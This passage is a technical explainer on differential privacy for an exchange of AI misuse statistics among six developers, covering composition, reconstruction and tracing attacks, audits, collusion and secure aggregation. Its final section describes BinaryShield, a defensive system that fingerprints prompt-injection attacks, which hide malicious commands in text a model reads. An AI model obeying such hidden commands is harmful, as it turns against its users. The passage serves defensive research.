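A privacy accountant is a method or program that tracks the running total of privacy loss over a series of releases. The zero-concentrated method is the simplest because it stores only one number, but the conversion at the end loses some accuracy. Steinke gives a sharper conversion that searches for the best value of t, lowering the total for 52 weekly tables from 4.05 to about 3.6.

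Rényi differential privacy keeps more detail. For each order q above 1, it sets a separate limit on

R_q = ln(E[e^((q−1)Z)]) / (q − 1)

The limits for each order add up across releases, and the accountant converts the total at whichever order gives the lowest epsilon. Zero-concentrated privacy is the special case in which the limit is ρq at every order q. If the accountant uses the true Rényi curve of the biased coin instead of that straight line, the total epsilon for 52 tables falls to about 3.4. Chourasia and colleagues explain that this is still above the exact 3.24 because converting at a single order loses information, even though the full curve determines the exact answer.

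In Gaussian differential privacy, a release has parameter μ (mu) if detecting an account is at least as hard for an observer as telling whether a single number came from a bell curve centred on 0 or one centred on μ, both with a standard deviation of 1. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ has a μ of Δ₂/σ. For several releases, the accountant adds the squares of the μs and takes the square root of the sum. The result is exact because a sum of Gaussian losses is also Gaussian.

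Steinke compares Laplace noise at an epsilon of 0.1 with Gaussian noise of the same variance, which here means a σ of about 14.1. Gaussian noise is worse for a single table, with an epsilon of about 0.27 at a delta of one in a million. But over repeated releases, the exact formula for Gaussian noise gives totals of about 1.0 for 12 tables, 2.3 for 52 and 6.9 for 365, all lower than the exact totals for Laplace noise. After 52 tables with Gaussian noise, μ is 0.51, so an observer who wrongly flags 1% of absent accounts would correctly detect at most about 3.5% of those present.

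Numerical accountants are programs that compute the whole distribution of the privacy loss. They divide the possible losses into narrow bins, calculate the probability of each bin for every release, and combine the releases by convolution, which gives the distribution of a sum of independent quantities. A fast Fourier transform makes this quick even for thousands of releases. Chourasia and colleagues compared their exact formula with two numerical accountants, Google's PLDAccountant and Microsoft's PRVAccountant. The results agreed closely for releases with an epsilon of 0.1, although the programs could become unstable at extreme values. A numerical accountant is probably the most practical choice for a series of releases that mixes Laplace and Gaussian tables.

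Whatever the method, the aggregator should record what noise it added, not just an epsilon and a delta for each table. Chourasia and colleagues show that a single epsilon-delta pair leaves out much of what is known about Gaussian noise, and that the error grows as releases accumulate. For example, 52 Gaussian tables with a σ of 30.5 together have an epsilon of 1 at a delta of one in a million. Each table alone satisfies an epsilon of about 0.15 with a delta of one in 100 million. Someone who kept only those pairs and combined them with the exact theorem would get a total epsilon of about 5.4.

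### When losses do not add

So far the account has appeared in every table. If it appears in only one, removing it would not change the probabilities for the other 51, so each of those contributes a ratio of 1 to the product in Steinke's proof. The account's total loss is then at most 0.1, however many tables the aggregator publishes. This rule, called parallel composition, applies when releases use separate parts of the data and each record belongs to only one part. The total epsilon is then the largest single epsilon rather than the sum.

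A misuse report that a developer counts only in the week it arrives is exposed to privacy loss from one weekly table, while an account that generates a report every week is exposed to loss from every table. The same series of tables can therefore have a yearly epsilon of 0.1 when the unit of protection is one report, by parallel composition, and 5.2 when it is one account, by basic composition. Parallel composition is also why the 20 figures in one weekly table have a combined epsilon of 0.1 and not 2.

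There are also cases in between. *Composition in Differential Privacy for General Granularity Notions* (Guerra-Balboa, Miranda-Pascual and colleagues, 2023) describes a set of hospitals that each publish a noisy count of the ambulances assigned to them. If no ambulance works with more than three hospitals, each ambulance's privacy loss adds up over at most three counts, even if there are a hundred hospitals. The total loss depends on the largest number of releases that any one record can affect.

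In misuse tables, the number of times an account can appear depends on what developers do with the accounts they catch. A permanently suspended account would normally appear only once, while one that receives only warnings could appear repeatedly. The published guarantee has to cover the repeatedly warned account unless a rule limits how often an account can appear.

Parallel composition also depends on how the publisher defines a change to the data. In the running example, a change adds or removes an account. Under some other definitions, a change replaces one record with another, keeping the total fixed. Replacing a report from March with one from April changes two weekly tables, so the loss can be the sum of two epsilons, or 0.2. Guerra-Balboa and colleagues prove that this sum is the right limit if each release, taken as a function of the whole dataset, satisfies the replacement definition.

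If each release satisfies that definition only for its own part of the data, the protection can disappear altogether. Guerra-Balboa and colleagues give the example of publishing the exact number of records in each part. Each count looks perfectly private on its own, because replacing a record with another in the same part leaves the count unchanged. But if the new record belongs to a different part, both parts' counts change, which reveals the replacement. Developers whose systems use different definitions would have to agree on one before combining their epsilons.

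### How much noise a yearly limit requires

The developers could start with a yearly limit instead of fixing the noise and calculating the total. Suppose they want a total epsilon of 1 for any account, the upper end of the range that Nissim and colleagues suggest, and a total delta of one in a million. An observer who started the year with a 1% suspicion could then end it at about 2.7% at most, apart from very rare outcomes.

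Under basic composition, each of 52 weekly tables can have an epsilon of 1/52, so the Laplace scale rises from 10 to 52. The exact theorem allows an epsilon of about 0.034 per table, which lowers the scale to about 30. For Gaussian noise, the year's tables are equivalent to one large table in which the account changes 52 figures by 1 each. Its Δ₂ is √52, or about 7.2, and the exact condition from Balle and Wang gives a σ of about 30.5. The next table shows the range containing 95% of errors in a single figure, if each account counts in one category per table.

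| Releases in the year | Laplace, basic | Laplace, exact | Gaussian, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | ±36 | ±36 | ±29 |
| 52 | ±156 | ±89 | ±60 |
| 365 | ±1,093 | ±241 | ±158 |

With Gaussian noise, the weekly tables need errors of about ±60, twice the ±30 of the original Laplace tables, which had a total yearly privacy loss of 3.2. In 19 weeks out of 20, a count of 4,000 phishing accounts would be off by at most about 1.5%, and a count of 600 malware developers by at most about 10%. Under basic composition, the error in the malware count could reach 26%. If an account could be counted in five categories a week, the Gaussian error range would grow by a factor of √5, to about ±134.

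The advantage of Gaussian noise comes from how it uses delta. For one table with one category per account, Laplace noise does well because it needs no delta. Over 52 tables, getting a low total means ignoring some extreme outcomes with either kind of noise, so Laplace noise loses that advantage. Kairouz and colleagues argue that there is "nothing special" about Gaussian noise for repeated queries, because the same variance formula is sufficient for both kinds. But their formula adds more noise than necessary. For a yearly total of 1, just outside the range in which they prove it for Laplace noise, it gives a standard deviation of about 76. By exact calculation, about 42 is enough for Laplace noise and 30.5 for Gaussian noise.

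Publishing less often also helps, and by more than the table shows. Monthly tables need about half the noise of weekly ones, and their counts are up to four times as large. But a developer might learn of a new campaign several weeks late.

Capping the number of weeks in which an account can be counted would reduce the noise further. If each account counted in at most four weekly tables a year, basic composition would allow an epsilon of 0.25 per table. The Laplace scale would be 4, and 95% of errors would fall within ±12, a fifth of the best result without such a cap. Each developer would have to keep a record for the rest of the year of how often it had counted each account. The cap would change little for accounts that developers suspend at once, but an account that received warnings in ten different weeks would be missing from six of the tables. The counts would therefore be too low in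 categories where misuse persists despite warnings.

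## What an attacker can recover from many noisy releases

The total epsilon of 3.2 for an account in all 52 weekly tables is an upper limit on privacy loss. How close a real attacker gets to that limit depends mostly on what the tables have in common and what the attacker already knows.

### Averaging

Suppose a category holds the same number of accounts in every release, and the aggregator adds fresh Laplace noise of scale 10 each time. A single published figure has a standard deviation of about 14.1. The average of k figures has a standard error of 14.1/√k, which is about 4 after 12 weekly tables, 2 after 52, and 0.7 after 365 daily tables. An observer who rounds the average of 365 figures to the nearest whole number gets the exact count about half the time. The median is more accurate than the average because Laplace noise has a sharp peak at zero, and its standard error after 52 weekly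 tables is about 1.5.

An observer who knows the count can tell whether a particular account is in it only by also knowing what the count would be without that account. An observer who knows this, and initially gives the account a 50% chance of being present, can guess right about 52% of the time from one table, 64% from 52 tables and 83% from 365. If the observer tolerates false alarms for 1% of absent accounts, they can detect only about 5% of the accounts that are present from 52 tables, while a total epsilon of 3.2 would allow up to about 25%. No other test would do noticeably better. The epsilon limit is higher because it also has to cover very rare outcomes.

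Averaging also fails if the accounts keep changing. If developers suspend accounts immediately and new ones replace them, the average of 52 weekly tables is a good estimate of a typical week, but each account has affected only one weekly count. For a count that doesn't change, the aggregator could reuse the old noise instead of generating new noise.

### Differencing

Suppose the aggregator publishes a second table that leaves out enterprise customers, and only one enterprise customer has accounts in the malware category. If the counts were exact, subtracting the second table's malware count from the first's would give that customer's number of accounts, say 12. With independent noise in both tables, the difference has a standard deviation of 20, which is enough to hide 12 accounts in a single week. But if developers warn the same 12 accounts every week, the average of 52 weekly differences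 has a standard error of about 2.8, which would make the customer's presence obvious.

This is consistent with the guarantee, which applies to single accounts, so the epsilon for a customer with 12 accounts can be as high as 1.2 per table. The second table doesn't increase that customer's privacy loss, because the customer isn't in it. It only gives an ordinary reader some of the knowledge about everyone else that an insider might already have.

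### Reconstruction from overlapping counts

With enough overlapping counts, an attacker can recover almost an entire dataset. Dinur and Nissim proved this in 2003, before differential privacy existed, and *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the proof. In the proof, each of n people has a secret yes-or-no value, and the attacker knows everything else about them. The attacker receives noisy answers to questions like "how many people in this group have a yes?"

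Suppose an attacker gets an answer for every possible group, and each answer is off by at most αn. The attacker then picks any list of secrets that fits all the answers to within αn. Dinur and Nissim proved that this list is wrong about at most 4αn people, so the attacker still recovers at least 80% of the secrets when the errors are as large as 5% of n.

To see why, suppose the list were wrong about more than 4αn people. Then it would have a false "no" for more than 2αn people or a false "yes" for more than 2αn. One of the groups consists of exactly the people with that error. For that group, the list's count differs from the true count by more than 2αn. The true count is within αn of the published answer, so the list's count cannot be, and the list would not have fitted.

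There are 2ⁿ possible groups, so nobody could publish an answer for every group in a large dataset. But Dinur and Nissim also found a practical attack that needs answers for only a number of random groups proportional to n. It works only if the errors are well below √n. Linear programming, a standard method, then finds in reasonable time a list that fits or nearly fits the answers.

*Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data* describes a faster version that chooses the groups in a regular pattern. Applied to 4,096 accounts and 8,192 counts with Laplace noise of scale 10, it would estimate each secret, coded as 0 or 1, with a standard error of about 0.31. Rounding the estimates would recover about 95% of the secrets. The noise is far too small to prevent this because its scale is well below √4,096, which is 64. Each account affects 4,096 of the counts, so its total epsilon is about 410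 under basic composition and 54 under the zero-concentrated formula. Either value is high enough to show that the privacy guarantee is weak.

The weekly table is much safer because its 20 categories do not overlap. Cohen and colleagues list histograms, which are counts of this kind, among the statistics a publisher can release privately with errors far below √n. The risk would grow if developers broke the counts down by country, customer type and model, or let analysts run their own queries. Some of the same researchers attacked Diffix, a commercial query system designed to prevent reconstruction with less noise than the theory calls for, and recovered data.

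### The 2010 US census

*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) is the largest demonstration of an attack on published statistics. Most of the team had worked for the Census Bureau, which had published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census. Many of these described single blocks, some with only one resident. The Bureau had swapped some households between locations but added no noise to the counts.

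Abowd and colleagues used 34 of the 180 sets of tables and treated every published count as an equation about the underlying records. In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, only one set of records fitted the equations. The records gave each person's sex, age band, race and ethnicity. Anyone could confirm, without seeing confidential data, that the solution was unique.

The team then simulated an attacker who knew people's names, addresses, sex and age, and wanted their race and ethnicity. It focused on 3.4 million people in the fully reconstructed blocks who were the only person of their sex and age band in their block, and whose race and ethnicity differed from the most common one there. The attack inferred race and ethnicity for 2.4 million of them and was right 95% of the time. Guessing in proportion to the block's racial and ethnic makeup would have been right about 20%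 of the time. When the team applied the Bureau's 2020 differential privacy system to the 2010 data, the attack's accuracy fell to 22%.

Critics had disputed the Bureau's earlier accounts of this experiment. *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (Ruggles and Van Riper, 2021) argued that guessing could do about as well as the reconstruction. *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* (Muralidhar, 2022) objected that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, and that each matches different identities to the records.

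The uniqueness result resolves Muralidhar's objection for the 97 million people, and Abowd and colleagues calculate that at most 20% of all records could differ in any other solution. The objection about chance is stronger. Across the whole population, the attack was right 78% of the time, but always guessing the block's most common race and ethnicity was right 77% of the time. With lower-quality commercial data about names and addresses, guessing was more accurate than the attack, at 46% compared with 41%. The tables revealed a lot about people who were unlike their neighbours, but little more than a guess would about anyone else. In a misuse table, the accounts most like those 3.4 million people would be the few in a rare category.

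*Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* (Desfontaines) reports that in June 2026 the US Department of Commerce banned noise from all Census Bureau statistics and told the Bureau to prefer coarser categories. *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (Wang, 2026) reports that the Bureau may publish fewer statistics because of the ban. Coarser categories give an attacker fewer equations to work with, but without noise each published statistic still provides an exact one.

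### Tracing a known person

Tracing attacks aim only to find out whether a particular person is in the data, and they can succeed with much more noise than reconstruction can. In 2008, Homer and colleagues showed that someone who had a person's DNA could tell whether that person had taken part in a genetic study. Besides the DNA, the attack needed only the published frequency of each genetic variant among the study's participants and the same frequencies for the general population. In response, the US National Institutes of Health changed its rules on access to such statistics.

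Each of n participants pulls every average towards their own value by about 1/n. This shift is too small to notice in one average, but over d averages the shifts add up to about d/n. An unrelated person's data also match the averages somewhat by chance, but this chance match grows only with √d. The attacker therefore scores how well the target's data match the published averages, subtracts the score of a random member of the population, and concludes that the target took part if the difference is large enough.

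The signal d/n exceeds the chance agreement √d when d is larger than n². Dwork and colleagues describe a proof that an attack of this kind works even if the averages, on a scale from −1 to 1, are off by 0.5. If the averages are exact and the attacker has good population figures, d need only be about as large as n. In general, the attack is guaranteed to trace only some participants, because the publisher might have used only a small random sample of them. But if the published averages depend only on the exact ones, as they do when a publisher just adds noise, the attack can trace everyone.

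A year of weekly tables contains 1,040 figures. With 5,000 accounts, n² is 25 million, which is so much larger that an attack relying on these averages alone would be hopeless. A report on a single campaign could be more exposed. If the developers published averages for 2,000 unrelated technical features of 30 accounts, d would be more than twice n².

Dwork and colleagues also find that the amount of noise these attacks can overcome matches, up to constant factors, the amount that differential privacy requires. A publisher who wants to answer that many questions and be safe from tracing therefore cannot use much less noise than differential privacy would add.

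### Measuring leakage with an audit

An audit turns an attack's success rate into a lower bound on epsilon. The auditor runs a procedure many times with a test record, called a canary, and many times without it, and counts how often an attack is wrong. If the procedure satisfies the definition, no attack can detect the canary more than e^ε times as often as it raises a false alarm, plus δ. Rearranged, this gives

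ε ≥ ln((1 − miss rate − δ) / false-alarm rate)

The number of runs is finite, so the auditor replaces both error rates with upper confidence limits.

This method works very well for the weekly table. Suppose the auditor runs the aggregator's program a million times with a test account and a million times without it, which takes little computing time. The attack reports the account as present whenever the published figure is at least as high as the true count with the account included. It detects the account in 50% of runs with the account and raises a false alarm in 45.2% of runs without it. At 95% confidence, the audit shows that epsilon is at least about 0.096, so the claimed 0.1 could be lowered only slightly. If a programmer had used a noise scale of 5 by mistake, the audit would give a lower bound of nearly 0.2.

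A whole year is harder to audit. With 1,000 simulated years of each kind and the 1% false-alarm rate used earlier, the auditor would expect about 10 false alarms and 54 detections, and the formula gives a lower bound of only 0.8. An auditor who assumes that the year's privacy loss follows a bell curve, which is nearly true here, can raise the bound to about 1.5, still below the exact total of 3.2. The gap remains even though the attack is the best one possible, because the total depends on outcomes far too rare to show up in 1,000 runs. A low audit result is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe.

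Most recent audits have tested the training of machine-learning models with added noise. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026) found that many of them contain a statistical error. An auditor has to choose a threshold, the score an attack must reach to count as a detection. Many auditors tried several thresholds on the same runs and reported the highest epsilon. In simulations at 95% confidence, this put the lower bound on epsilon above the true value in up to 19% of audits instead of 5%, which could lead an auditor to accuse a correct system of a violation.

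Dorseuil and colleagues recalculated six earlier audits with valid methods. The table shows the results for three of them.

| What the attacker can do | Claimed ε of 1 | Claimed ε of 4 | Highest claim shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| See inside the training process | 0.04 | 1.8 | 12.0 of 16 |
| See only the finished model, trained from worst-case starting weights | 0.16 | 2.7 | 8.1 of 10 |
| See only the finished model, trained normally | 0.20 | 0.9 | 1.1 of 8 |

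For claims of 4 and above, the attacker who could see inside training reached 46% to 75% of the theoretical bound, compared with 78% to 88% under the original method. The bottom row is closest to a realistic outside attacker, but even there the auditors chose a canary that was easy to detect. Small differences between the rows mean little because the three audits used different numbers of runs and one used a stricter confidence level. The figures for a claim of 1 may also be low in large part because the valid statistical methods are cautious and a small privacy loss takes many runs to detect.

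Training hundreds of models takes a lot of compute, so some auditors train only one. They include or exclude each of many canaries at random, then count how often the attack correctly guesses which were included. After correction, two such audits found an epsilon of about 3.1 and 4.4 where the claimed value was 8, even though the attacker could see inside training. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports results that match the theoretical bound for several kinds of private algorithm. These include algorithms with a nonzero delta, for which the paper says earlier single-run audits had always fallen short. At least part of the gap in older audits therefore came from the audits themselves.

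### Which sharing programmes leak most

A finished model hides the steps that produced it, which probably explains much of the bottom row. A weekly table lacks this protection because the aggregator publishes every noisy figure. Apart from the noise, the table's main protection is that most readers don't know what the counts would be without a given account.

How much an observer knows about the other accounts can make a large difference. Suppose that developers would count an account, if it were included, under malware in 26 of the year's 52 weeks, and that an observer knows which weeks. An observer who also knows about every other account can correctly tell whether the account was counted about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An outsider who doesn't know about the other accounts has to compare the average count for those 26 weeks with the average for the other 26. If about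 600 other accounts come and go independently, the true count varies by about 24 from week to week, which is more than the noise, and the outsider would be right only about 52.5% of the time.

If most of the accounts in a category are the same every week, this natural variation mostly disappears, and the outsider's comparison becomes nearly as good as the insider's. Overlapping tables have a similar effect, since subtracting one from another cancels out the accounts they share. Some readers have inside knowledge from the start, such as a developer that contributed to the total or someone running the only campaign in a category.

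A single table of separate categories, filled mostly with newly suspended accounts and read by outsiders, would leak far less than the upper bound given by the composition theorems. But in the running example, the most interested readers are the six developers who supplied the counts, so they should choose the noise to protect against the observer who is right 60% of the time.

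## When the same person appears in several developers' data

In the running example, six developers send their counts to one aggregator. Each could instead publish its own weekly table, with an epsilon of 0.1 for each account. If every person used only one developer's models, the tables would cover separate people, and by parallel composition nobody's privacy loss would exceed 0.1 a week. But someone who misuses AI models has good reason to hold accounts with several developers, because they can still use the others if one suspends them.

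Suppose a person has one account with each of four developers, and all four count that person every week. By basic composition, the four tables released each week have a combined epsilon of 0.4, and the year's 208 tables have 20.8. Under zero-concentrated accounting, each table has a rho of 0.005, so the total rho is 1.04. With a delta of one in a million, the yearly epsilon is 1.04 + 2√(1.04 × 13.8), or about 8.6. An exact calculation gives about 7.4. Apart from very rare outcomes, an observer who started the year with a 1% suspicion could reach at most 20% from one developer's tables and at most 94% from all four.

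A real attacker would again fall short of the limit. An attacker who knew about every other account at all four developers and started from even odds would guess right about 76% of the time, compared with 64% with only one developer's tables.

A combined table has the same problem, since the person's total epsilon across the four accounts is still 0.4. No developer could discover this from its own records, which contain only one of the four accounts.

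### What separate releases reveal together

Overlap harms privacy far more when the releases contain no noise. Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, studied k-anonymity, which blurs details such as age and postcode until each person shares them with at least k − 1 others. In their invented example, two hospitals publish k-anonymous patient files. Alice's employer knows her age and postcode and that she went to both hospitals. Four records in one file and six in the other could be hers, but AIDS is the only diagnosis that appears in both groups, so the employer can infer that she has it.

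Ganta and colleagues then tried this on two census datasets. They drew two samples from each, with 5,000 people in common, and anonymised the samples separately with k set to 5. For each shared person, they compared the occupations listed in the person's two groups. This left only one possible occupation for about 12% of the shared people in one dataset and about 60% in the other. Two stricter variants of k-anonymity also leaked information.

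Differential privacy resists such attacks whatever else the attacker knows, so Ganta and colleagues conclude that an organisation can design its release without keeping track of everyone else's. This holds for each release's own guarantee, but a person who appears in four releases has four privacy losses, and someone still has to add them up to find that person's total.

Liu and Li (2026), in *Cross-Silo De-Anonymization Under Local Differential Privacy*, treat one person's records across all silos (separately held datasets) as the unit of protection. They confirm that the epsilons add across silos, as they do across weeks.

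They also show that two silos can reveal together what neither reveals alone. Let Z be a secret yes-or-no fact and U a fair coin flip. One silo records U. The other records U if Z is "no" and the opposite of U if Z is "yes". Each record by itself is a coin flip, but anyone who compares the two learns Z. If both silos protect their records with randomised response, which flips each answer with a fixed probability, the pair still reveals about 0.04 bits about Z at an epsilon of 1, and about 5 millionths of a bit at 0.1. A developer that checked only its own table would miss this leak, though the leak is tiny at the weekly table's epsilon.

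Liu and Li's main result is the number of silos an attacker needs to pick one unknown person out of a population of n. Each silo gives one randomised yes-or-no answer about that person, and the attacker knows everyone's true answers. The attack starts to work at a threshold of roughly 8 ln(n)/ε² silos, and in simulations it succeeded half the time at about 1.5 times that number. With 100,000 people and an ε of 0.1, the formula gives about 9,200 silos. Liu and Li prove that, beyond the threshold, silos using randomised response cannot prevent identification unless they coordinate.

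Six developers are far fewer than 9,200 silos. But in the model, the attacker initially considers everyone equally likely, whereas a bank or a rival may start with a name and want only to confirm it. For a named suspect, the relevant limit is the sum of the epsilons, which gives even six developers a reason to coordinate.

### Why matching accounts is itself a privacy problem

The developers could restore the weekly epsilon of 0.1 with a joint cap, under which only one developer counts each person in a given week. According to *DPolicy* (2025), software usually enforces a cap inside one organisation by keeping at most k records with the same privacy ID. A joint cap would need an ID that all six developers share.

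To recognize the same person in each other's data, the developers would have to compare email addresses, phone numbers or payment details. If they exchanged lists of the accounts they had counted, each would learn whom its competitors suspect, including people suspected by mistake. Scrambling the addresses with a hash function helps little, because anyone with a list of known addresses can scramble those too and look for matches. Cryptographic matching can hide everyone who isn't on both lists, but the people on both are the most sensitive to reveal, since two developers have flagged them. Even if a developer were only told not to count an account, it would learn that another developer had counted the same person.

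Matching also works worst for people who give each developer a different address, and they may well be the ones running organised campaigns.

The alternative is to assume that anyone might have an account with all six developers. Each developer would then use a sixth of the epsilon, and the Laplace scale of its table would rise from 10 to 60, with 95% of errors within about ±180 instead of ±30. With Gaussian noise and a yearly epsilon of 1, this range would grow only by a factor of √6, from ±60 to about ±146. Most people would get more protection than they need.

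### User-level protection in federated learning

*ULDP-FL* (Kato, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) addresses the same problem in federated learning, where several organisations train one model by exchanging model updates instead of data. Its example is a customer who uses several credit card companies. Earlier methods protected single records within each company but gave no useful guarantee for all of the customer's records together.

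One way to get such a guarantee is to cap the number of records per person and convert the guarantee for one record into one for a group. Kato and colleagues show that the converted guarantee can be very weak when delta is above zero. For a typical training run with an epsilon of 2.85 per record, the conversion gave an epsilon of 2,100 for a group of 32 records and 11,400 for 64. Multiplying 2.85 by 32 would give only 91. The difference is largely due to delta, which grows exponentially with the size of the group. Keeping the group's delta at one in 100,000 therefore requires a far smaller delta per record, which means a larger epsilon per record. The conversion may also overestimate the privacy loss somewhat.

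Another simple method clips each organisation's whole update to a maximum length C. Since one person could influence every organisation's update, the sensitivity of the sum is C times the number of organisations. The noise has to grow in proportion, and in the experiments it ruined the model's accuracy.

Kato and colleagues' own method clips each person's contribution instead. In every round:

1. Each organisation trains a separate copy of the model on each person's records, which produces one update per person.
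2. It clips each update to length C and multiplies it by a weight. A person's weights across all organisations add up to 1.
3. It sums the weighted updates and adds its share of the Gaussian noise.
4. A server combines the organisations' results and sends out the new model.

However many records or organisations a person has, that person can change the sum by at most C.

The experiments covered credit card fraud, handwritten digits and two medical datasets, with four to six organisations in most tests. The method was usually almost as accurate as the weaker protections, with a far smaller epsilon for the whole person, but it was still less accurate than training without privacy. It did worse when there were few people and each had only one or two kinds of digit. When each person had very few records, capping and converting was sometimes more accurate, and in a few cases its epsilon was reasonable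 too.

The simplest weights are equal, for instance one sixth at each of six organisations. Kato and colleagues assume that the organisations have already matched their users, but equal weights don't require this, because an organisation can apply a weight of one sixth without knowing where else a person has records. But someone with records at only one organisation then has a sixth of the influence they could safely have. When most of a person's records were at one organisation, equal weights fell further behind as the number of organisations rose, in tests with 5, 20 and 50.

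Weighting updates in proportion to the number of records a person has at each organisation produced better models, but it requires matching people across organisations and reveals where their records are. Kato and colleagues designed a protocol to hide the record counts. The organisations multiply their counts for each person by a secret number that the server doesn't know. The server adds up the disguised counts, inverts each total and returns the result encrypted. Each organisation can then weight its updates without decrypting anything, and the secret number cancels out. The protocol protects the counts, but not the shared list of users it starts from. Its running time also grows with model size and the number of users, and the timing tests used small models.

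For a table of misuse counts, equal weights don't avoid the extra noise. If each account counted as one sixth, the aggregator would have to multiply the total by six to return it to the original scale, which would also multiply the noise by six.

### Questions that depend on other developers' answers

Developers would read each other's tables. If one developer's table showed a jump in phishing, another might split its own phishing count by country the following week, and the first might respond with a further breakdown. Vadhan and Wang began the study of this back-and-forth questioning, called concurrent composition, partly because several organisations might run query systems on some of the same people.

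The proof that the usual totals apply to systems without a delta extends the biased-coin argument of Kairouz and colleagues. The difficult part was finding a single method that imitates a system from one coin flip, whatever strategy an attacker follows. Once one flip replaces each system, the order of the questions no longer matters.

Lyu (2022) proved in *Composition Theorems for Interactive Differential Privacy* that the exact totals also hold for systems with a delta, for which Vadhan and Wang had only a weaker bound. Lyu also proved that Rényi limits and rhos add up as usual even when an attacker switches between systems. This justifies adding the rhos of the 208 tables even if each developer chooses its next breakdown after reading the others' tables.

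These theorems assume fixed data, but the data in a weekly exchange keep changing, and an attacker can influence them by opening accounts in response to last week's figures. *Concurrent Composition for Differentially Private Continual Mechanisms* (Henzinger, Safavi and Vadhan, 2024) proves that the same totals hold when an attacker chooses both the questions and the changes to the data, as long as each system's epsilon and delta are fixed in advance. The result applies whether the protection is for a whole user or a single event.

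They found one exception, for people who appear in only one system's data. Parallel composition holds if every system has a delta of zero, but it can fail otherwise. In their counterexample, each system breaks with probability δ when it receives its first input. A broken system signals that it has broken, then publishes its next input in full. An attacker can start many such systems, wait until one breaks, and only then send it the sensitive record. With ℓ systems, this works with probability 1 − (1 − δ)^ℓ, so the deltas of all the systems count, including those that never receive the record. For six developers, each with a delta of one in a billion, the difference is a few in a billion, but it would matter more with thousands of systems.

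Developers are more likely to break, by accident, a condition that Henzinger and colleagues set for systems built from private parts. The decision to publish something, or to ask a new question, may depend on figures that have already been made private, but not on the raw data. If a developer published a special malware table only in weeks when its exact count had risen, the table's existence would reveal the rise, however much noise the table contained. The developer could safely base the same decision on last week's noisy figures.

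### Who adds the noise

In the running example, the aggregator adds the noise, so it sees all six developers' exact counts. If the developers don't want to trust the aggregator, each can add noise of scale 10 to its own count before sending it. The variances of the six independent noises add, so the standard deviation of the noise in the total rises by a factor of √6, from 14.1 to 34.6.

Secure aggregation lets the developers avoid both problems. In a common version, every pair of developers agrees on a random number, which one adds to its count and the other subtracts from its own. Each masked count looks random to the aggregator, but the masks cancel in the total. Since the aggregator sees only the total, only the total needs the full amount of noise, and each developer can add noise with only a sixth of the variance. Kato and colleagues split their noise this way.

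| Who adds the noise | Standard deviation in the total | Protection from the aggregator |
|---|---|---|
| The aggregator | 14.1 | None |
| Each developer, in full | 34.6 | Noise in each developer's table |
| Each developer, one sixth of the variance | 14.1 | Secure aggregation, plus noise in the total |

The noise shares protect less well against insiders. Epsilon already accounts for a developer that subtracts its own counts from the total, but not for one that knows part of the noise. A developer that subtracts its own noise share leaves five sixths of the noise variance, and several developers working together can remove more.

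The table below shows how much privacy protection remains when some developers pool their shares to learn about an account held by a developer outside their group. It uses the Gaussian noise that gives an account appearing in all 52 weekly tables a yearly epsilon of 1, with delta still at one in a million.

| Developers colluding | Standard deviation left | Yearly epsilon against them |
|---|---|---|
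| None | 30.5 | 1.0 |
| One | 27.8 | 1.1 |
| Three | 21.6 | 1.5 |
| Five | 12.5 | 2.7 |

A developer that secretly adds no noise weakens everyone's protection in the same way, and the aggregator could not easily notice because it receives only the total. Because the participants are separate institutions, Kato and colleagues assume that they follow the protocol and don't collude. That may be reasonable for hospitals, but it is riskier for competitors with an interest in each other's numbers.

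The developers can allow for collusion by adding larger shares of noise. To withstand any two colluders, each would add a quarter of the required variance instead of a sixth, which would raise the standard deviation of the total by only about 22%. To withstand five, each would have to add the full amount, and the standard deviation would again rise by a factor of √6. Vadhan and Wang point out that, in general, protection against a coalition of all the other parties requires each party's own messages to be differentially private.

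When the aggregator adds the noise, no developer knows it, so colluding developers cannot subtract it. They could still reduce the noise by averaging if the aggregator sent each of them a separately noised copy of the table. *Multi-tier Differential Private Query Release* (2026) warns about this in data markets, where buyers can combine their purchases into a more accurate answer than any of them was allowed. Averaging six copies of the weekly table would reduce the noise to a standard deviation of about 5.8, and the copies would have a combined epsilon of 0.6. The aggregator can avoid this by sending every developer the same copy.

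### Microsoft's BinaryShield

Microsoft researchers designed the closest published system to an exchange of AI misuse data, for use between services inside a single company. *Cross-Service Threat Intelligence in LLM Services using Privacy-Preserving Fingerprints* (Gill, Isak and Dressman, 2025) starts from the problem that privacy rules stop a company's chatbot, coding agent and other AI services from showing each other their users' prompts. One service may therefore miss an attack for months after another has caught it. The attacks are prompt injections, which hide malicious commands in text that a model reads.

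The BinaryShield system turns a suspicious prompt into a fingerprint. It first replaces names, account numbers and other personal details with placeholders. A language model then converts the remaining text into 768 numbers that represent its meaning, and BinaryShield records only the sign of each number, as a 0 or a 1. Finally, it applies randomised response to every bit. With the privacy parameter α set to 2, each bit keeps its value with probability e² / (e² + 1), or 88%, so on average about 92 of the 768 bits flip. The service that received the prompt sends the fingerprint to other services, which search their logs for fingerprints that differ from it in few enough bits.

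The main experiment tested whether BinaryShield could match attack prompts with versions that GPT-4o had rewritten. For complete paraphrases, BinaryShield had an F1 score of 0.94, compared with 0.77 for SimHash, an older fingerprinting method based on the words in a text. The F1 score accounts for both missed matches and false alarms, and its maximum is 1. When GPT-4o replaced at most ten words, both methods had almost perfect scores.

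Gill and colleagues also hid attacks among up to 100,000 entries, most of them ordinary conversations. BinaryShield ranked the right match first for 79.2% of attacks, compared with 85.3% for the original, unprotected numbers. It placed the right match in the top five for 92.9% of attacks, compared with 96.5%. The fingerprints took up a sixty-fourth of the space, and searches were up to 38 times as fast. The noise reduces accuracy only slightly, but with α at 2 it doesn't give much formal protection.

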